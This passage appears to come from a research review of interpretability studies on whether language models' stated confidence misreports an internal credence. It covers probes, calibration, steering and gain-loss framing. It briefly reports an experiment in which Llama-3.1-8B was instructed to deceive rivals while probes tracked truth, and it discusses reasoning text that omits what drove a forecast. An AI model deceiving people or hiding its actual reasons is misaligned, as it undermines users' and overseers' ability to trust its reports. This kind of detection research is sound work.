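| Probe tested on a version absent from its training | 0.73–0.83 |

A classifier given only the words of the prompt did better than the probes. Bedoui and colleagues still see evidence that the probes detect something beyond wording, because they worked fairly well on a type of framing that was not in their training data. This evidence would be more convincing if they had also tested the word-based classifier on that framing, since some words may predict a model's style in every type of framing.

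The position of the probe matters even more. Bedoui and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the model's reply, after the whole reply was in the context, so the probe could have detected the style of the finished text rather than the state that produced it. Some versions also added information. One said that the person worried about effects on their relationships, which is a good reason for a different reply. A model can also read more or less into a message without changing its credence in any fact.

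A test of gain-loss framing would have to avoid these problems together. Its training set could contain statements with known answers, such as "the expedition reached the summit" and "the expedition failed to reach the summit", with equal numbers of true and false statements in each wording so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the wording. The required answer would also have to differ from the truth in some cases, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the answer the model was about to give. A classifier based only on the words would show how much of the result the text alone could explain.

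Training a separate probe for each wording could create a difference that isn't there. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. When he trained a new probe for each version, using only conversations with allies, the AUROCs for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe, trained on another version, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. With one version, both probes were perfect on allies, but on the same conversations with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

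A fixed probe can fail too. Probes trained on the game with a stated bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while new probes reached 1.000. For gain and loss wording, it would be safest to train one probe on both wordings and report its results alongside those of separate probes.

The layer being probed would matter as well. A model has to subtract to recognise that a 30 percent chance of failure is a 70 percent chance of success. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for arithmetic appear in much later layers than those for simple facts, and that they weaken quickly as the number of operations grows. A probe at an early layer might therefore give different readings for the two wordings because the model had not yet worked out that they are equivalent.

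## Whether stated confidence misreports an internal signal that the model uses

If a model has a credence but misreports it, its activations should contain a signal that reflects its confidence better than the number it writes, and the model should rely on that signal when it acts. Several studies from 2026 looked for such a signal, mostly by measuring how confident a model is that its own answer is right.

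### Probes and stated probabilities in forecasting

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast news events. The researchers come from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which develops forecasting models. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting. Given a question, usually with a few news articles, it generated written reasoning, then a short answer and the probability that the answer was right. One question was which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence.

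The researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would turn out to be correct. They compared the probe with the stated probability by expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Expected calibration error is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence across groups of forecasts with similar confidence, weighted by group size. On 3,020 forecasts, the error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probability. The model was overconfident mainly when it was most confident. Answers it gave a probability of about 0.93 were right 70 percent of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44 percent of the time.

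This doesn't show that the probe had found a more accurate belief. Both measures had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A rule that replaced 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would remove much of the error without access to the model's internals. In a separate test on competition mathematics, the researchers applied this kind of correction to another model's stated confidence. The corrected confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143), although the probe was still better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

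The results for two general-purpose models are stronger evidence of unreported information. The probe's calibration error was 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 0.287 and 0.255 for the stated probabilities. In GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also had a higher AUROC (0.783 compared with 0.691), and the advantage remained after the researchers removed cases in which the written reasoning had already given a probability. Rescaling the stated probabilities could not close that gap, because AUROC depends only on their order. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage in AUROC was no longer clear after a similar check.

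Calibration error can also make stated confidence look more informative than it is. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. On 842 of them, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement between repeated answers (0.037 compared with 0.070). But the stated values mostly stayed close to the models' overall accuracy, and their resolution, a standard measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was only half that of agreement.

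### How much the model settles before it reasons

Sarfati and colleagues also tested how much of a forecast depends on written reasoning. They gave a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer at once. Its average stated confidence on each question was nearly the same as when it reasoned, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set. For 67 percent of questions, the immediate answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

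This suggests that the wording of a question could affect a forecast before the model writes any reasoning. That is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that probabilities for the same case depend considerably on the reasoning text, because a model's average for each question can stay the same while its individual answers vary. The two studies also used different models.

In the 8B model, a probe at the end of the prompt already predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.76. The model had not answered by then, so the probe could only distinguish easier questions from harder ones. Some questions were much easier because an article mentioned the correct answer. The model got 86 to 94 percent of those right, compared with 26 to 33 percent of the others. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the articles contained a promising answer. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar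 problem with probes that predicted whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. On factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the prompt usually did at least as well as the earliest successful probe.

### When the evidence changes

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning reflected what drove a forecast by removing news articles from the prompt one at a time. They measured how far the stated probability moved and how much the reasoning text changed beyond its normal variation. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.22 across 1,303 comparisons. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 comparisons, but in 107 of those the reasoning didn't change beyond normal variation.

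Changes in the probe's reading followed changes in the forecast more closely, with a correlation of 0.57. Unlike the other correlation, this one includes 489 cases in which the researchers inserted a misleading article, for a total of 1,792, so the two aren't directly comparable. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84 percent of all cases, and in 79 percent of the 107 cases where the reasoning didn't change.

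The probe exposed reasoning that left out an influence on the forecast, though Sarfati and colleagues describe it as a lie detector. The stated probability had moved along with the probe's reading, so the two share information. This doesn't show that a fixed credence lies behind changing answers, because the evidence had changed and a credence should have changed with it.

### Changing the signal to change the behaviour

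A probe can't show whether a model uses the information it reads, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief-like representation. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by changing the activations. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Princeton University, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured confidence in two ways:

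- Token-based confidence was the probability of the chosen option, which they rescaled to match the model's accuracy on other questions.
- Written confidence was the model's rating of its answer in a separate request, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The researchers then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. Each measure helped predict when a model would abstain, even after controlling for the other measure and the question's difficulty. GPT-4o, for example, answered about half the time when its token-based confidence was 77 percent, and more often when that confidence was higher.

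For the intervention, they used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are available. It had four steps:

1. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could abstain. For each, they subtracted the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer.
2. They chose 25 questions with a large difference and 25 with a small one, and balanced the positions of the chosen answers.
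3. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt in each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, v, was a direction from low to high confidence.
4. On 500 other questions, they replaced the activations h at one layer with h + αv. A positive α should raise confidence and a negative α should lower it.

Gemma abstained on 66.5 percent of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Without any push, it abstained on about 28 percent.

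The controls exclude several simple explanations. Gemma answered every question in step 1 correctly, so v didn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The balancing in step 2 makes a preference for a particular option number an unlikely explanation. General damage to the model would not easily explain why opposite pushes had opposite effects. The researchers also compared each question with and without the intervention, and adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the results.

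But the way they built v makes the result less surprising. The two groups differed in both Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its tendency to abstain, so adding v could change abstention directly. The researchers attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26 percent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. However, Gemma always chose the most probable option, so a shift of probability away from abstaining is very close to the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

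They also tested whether the two measures of confidence came from the same internal state. Gemma's activations just before it answered, when it had no option to abstain, accounted for 39 percent of the variation in written confidence and 58 percent of the variation in token-based confidence. Once the activations were included, adding either measure barely improved predictions of the other. The researchers conclude that each measure captures part of a richer internal state.

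The model's internal state may not contain a single credence. Written and token-based confidence had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 in the four models, and the same activations could contain two separate signals. The simplest distortion view, in which each report reflects the same hidden number with different errors, is therefore only one possible explanation of the results.

In another part of the study, the researchers told GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen to abstain below a given level of confidence, and all three abstained more as that level rose. Gemma mostly ignored the same instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80 percent of questions when the required confidence was 100 percent. So wording can determine whether a model applies a decision threshold at all, even if its confidence in the answer stays the same.

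### Where the written number is formed

A model could compute its confidence only when asked for it, or compute it earlier and then retrieve the result. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompts gave a trivia question and the model's answer, then started a new line and asked for a confidence rating. Activations at the line break couldn't reflect the request for a rating, because activations never depend on later text.

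The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, found that confidence was already present at the line break:

- Adding a high- or low-confidence direction there raised or lowered the written rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, it was strongest in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the information moves from one place to the other.
- Replacing the answer's activations with averages pushed the rating to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone partly repaired it.
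- Copying the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the rating. Copying them between two high-confidence questions had no comparable effect, so the transfer of unrelated content doesn't explain the change.

As a control, they repeated these interventions at the token just after the line break, where they had little or no effect. Preventing the last token from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, cutting the last token's connection to the line break changed about 21 percent.

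In this setting, then, a written rating reports an evaluation that the model had largely made before the request. The rating isn't just a copy of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10 percent of its variation, while activations at the line break explained 38 percent.

But gain or loss wording could still affect an evaluation that is ready before the request, because the model reads the question before it reaches the line break. These experiments show where researchers could look for such an effect, but not whether it exists.

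### Confidence or readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a later study by Dharshan Kumaran, tested what written confidence represents. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of models, question sets, prompts and rating formats, written confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average difference in AUROC of 0.16. For token-based confidence, this difference averaged close to zero.

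A difference like this could arise even if written confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Suppose a model shows an answer whenever its confidence is above 0.6. Its confidence predicts every decision perfectly, but it predicts correctness perfectly only if every answer above 0.6 is right and every answer below is wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of written confidence that token-based confidence could predict. In models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance.

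The activations showed a similar pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, immediately after the answer and before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles. Kumaran also isolated the part of the written-confidence direction that didn't overlap with token-based confidence. Pushing the activations along this part towards low confidence made the model abstain more often.

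Written confidence may partly report how ready a model is to commit to an answer, but a mistaken credence would produce much the same results. Someone who is wrongly sure of an answer will stand by it, so their confidence predicts their behavior better than it predicts whether they are right. The comparison between probes has a similar limitation, because a model can represent only which answers it takes to be correct, not which ones are. Kumaran accepts that written confidence may still be a form of confidence.

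Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found evidence that confidence and commitment are different. The three reasoning models they studied often reached an answer and then went back to check it, typically starting with a word such as "Wait". The researchers derived a confidence direction from the models' ratings of their proposed answers, and a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. Pushing the models along either direction strongly changed the probability of going back. But the ratings differed by 4.3 to 6.1 points, on a scale from 0 to 9, between opposite pushes along the confidence direction, and by only 0.6 to 1.2 points between opposite pushes along the commitment direction.

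If a rating simply reported readiness to commit, the commitment direction should have moved it more than it did. But the comparison is biased towards the confidence direction, because the researchers derived it at the point where the model gives its rating and derived the commitment direction earlier. The confidence direction still worked well at both points, so the two signals probably overlap without being identical.

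### Why a signal that guides behaviour may not be a credence

A model can use a stable internal signal that isn't a degree of belief. Suppose a model's readiness to answer depends on c − T, where c is its credence that the answer is right and T is its decision threshold. As with choices, if an intervention changes only whether the model answers, we can't tell whether c rose or T fell, so a signal for c − T would pass the same test as a signal for c.

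Changing the penalty for a wrong answer would help to distinguish a signal for readiness to answer from a signal for credence. If a wrong answer loses ten points instead of one, a sensible model should become less ready to answer, but its credence that the answer is right should stay the same. A signal that fell when the penalty rose would be closer to readiness than to credence. Offering bets for and against the model's answer, with equal prizes, would also help. Raising a readiness signal might make the model more willing to take both bets, which a higher credence would not do.

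Even a model's genuine credence that its answer is right differs from its credence in the event the prompt describes. If c is now the model's credence that an operation will succeed, and it gives the answer it considers more probable to a yes-or-no question about the outcome, its confidence in that answer is the larger of c and 1 − c.

| Question | Credence in success | Answer | Confidence in the answer |
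|---|---|---|---|
| Will the operation succeed? | 0.70 | Yes | 0.70 |
| Will the operation fail? | 0.70 | No | 0.70 |
| Will the operation fail? | 0.30 | Yes | 0.70 |

If a change of wording lowered the model's credence in success from 0.70 to 0.30, its answer would switch from success to failure, but its confidence in its answer would still be 0.70. A probe for confidence in the answer would miss this framing effect. The difference between confidence in an answer and credence in success is even clearer when a prompt states that success has a 60 percent chance. When asked for that chance, a model can be almost certain that "60 percent" is the right answer while having a credence of only 0.60 in success. Similarly, the large shift in Gemini 2.5 Pro's self-rated confidence in Zhang and colleagues' advice experiment doesn't show that its credence in a good outcome changed.

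The forecasting study comes closest to measuring credence in an event. If a model answers that a hearing will take place at a particular court, its confidence in that answer is also its credence that the hearing will be held there. But Sarfati and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether the model's chosen answer was right. The probe doesn't give a probability for each of the other courts, and its training doesn't ensure that its readings for a claim and its negation would add up to one.

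### The missing test with gain and loss wording

These studies support one part of the distortion view, that activations can contain information about confidence that a written number leaves out. They also show that changing confidence-related activations can change behaviour. But none of them compared matched gain and loss descriptions of the same event, so they don't show that any such signal stays the same when the wording changes from gains to losses.

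The closest evidence comes from studies that changed the scale on which models report their confidence. Cheng and colleagues report that their confidence direction was robust across a scale from 0 to 9, a scale from 1 to 100, and the words "low", "medium" and "high". In the much smaller Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh and colleagues found that ratings from 0 to 100 correlated at only 0.13 with ratings in five verbal categories. Gain-loss framing instead changes the description of what the confidence is about.

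Researchers still need to measure a model's internal credence in the described event under both wordings, and to intervene on the signal they measure. They could train a probe on both wordings, as in the test proposed for truth probes, but use events with known probabilities, such as draws from an urn. They could then apply the probe to operations with no stated chance of success. If the model has one stable credence, the probe's readings for success under gain wording and failure under loss wording should add up to one.

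Researchers could test whether the model uses the internal confidence reading by copying the activations behind it from the gain version to the loss version, as in the experiments on written confidence. Suppose the original readings implied different chances of success, and copying the activations brought the model's stated probabilities, bets and advice into line with the gain version. The wording would then have affected a credence that the model uses. If the readings already agreed and copying the activations changed nothing, the framing effect would have to come from how the model values the outcomes or how it turns a credence into an answer.
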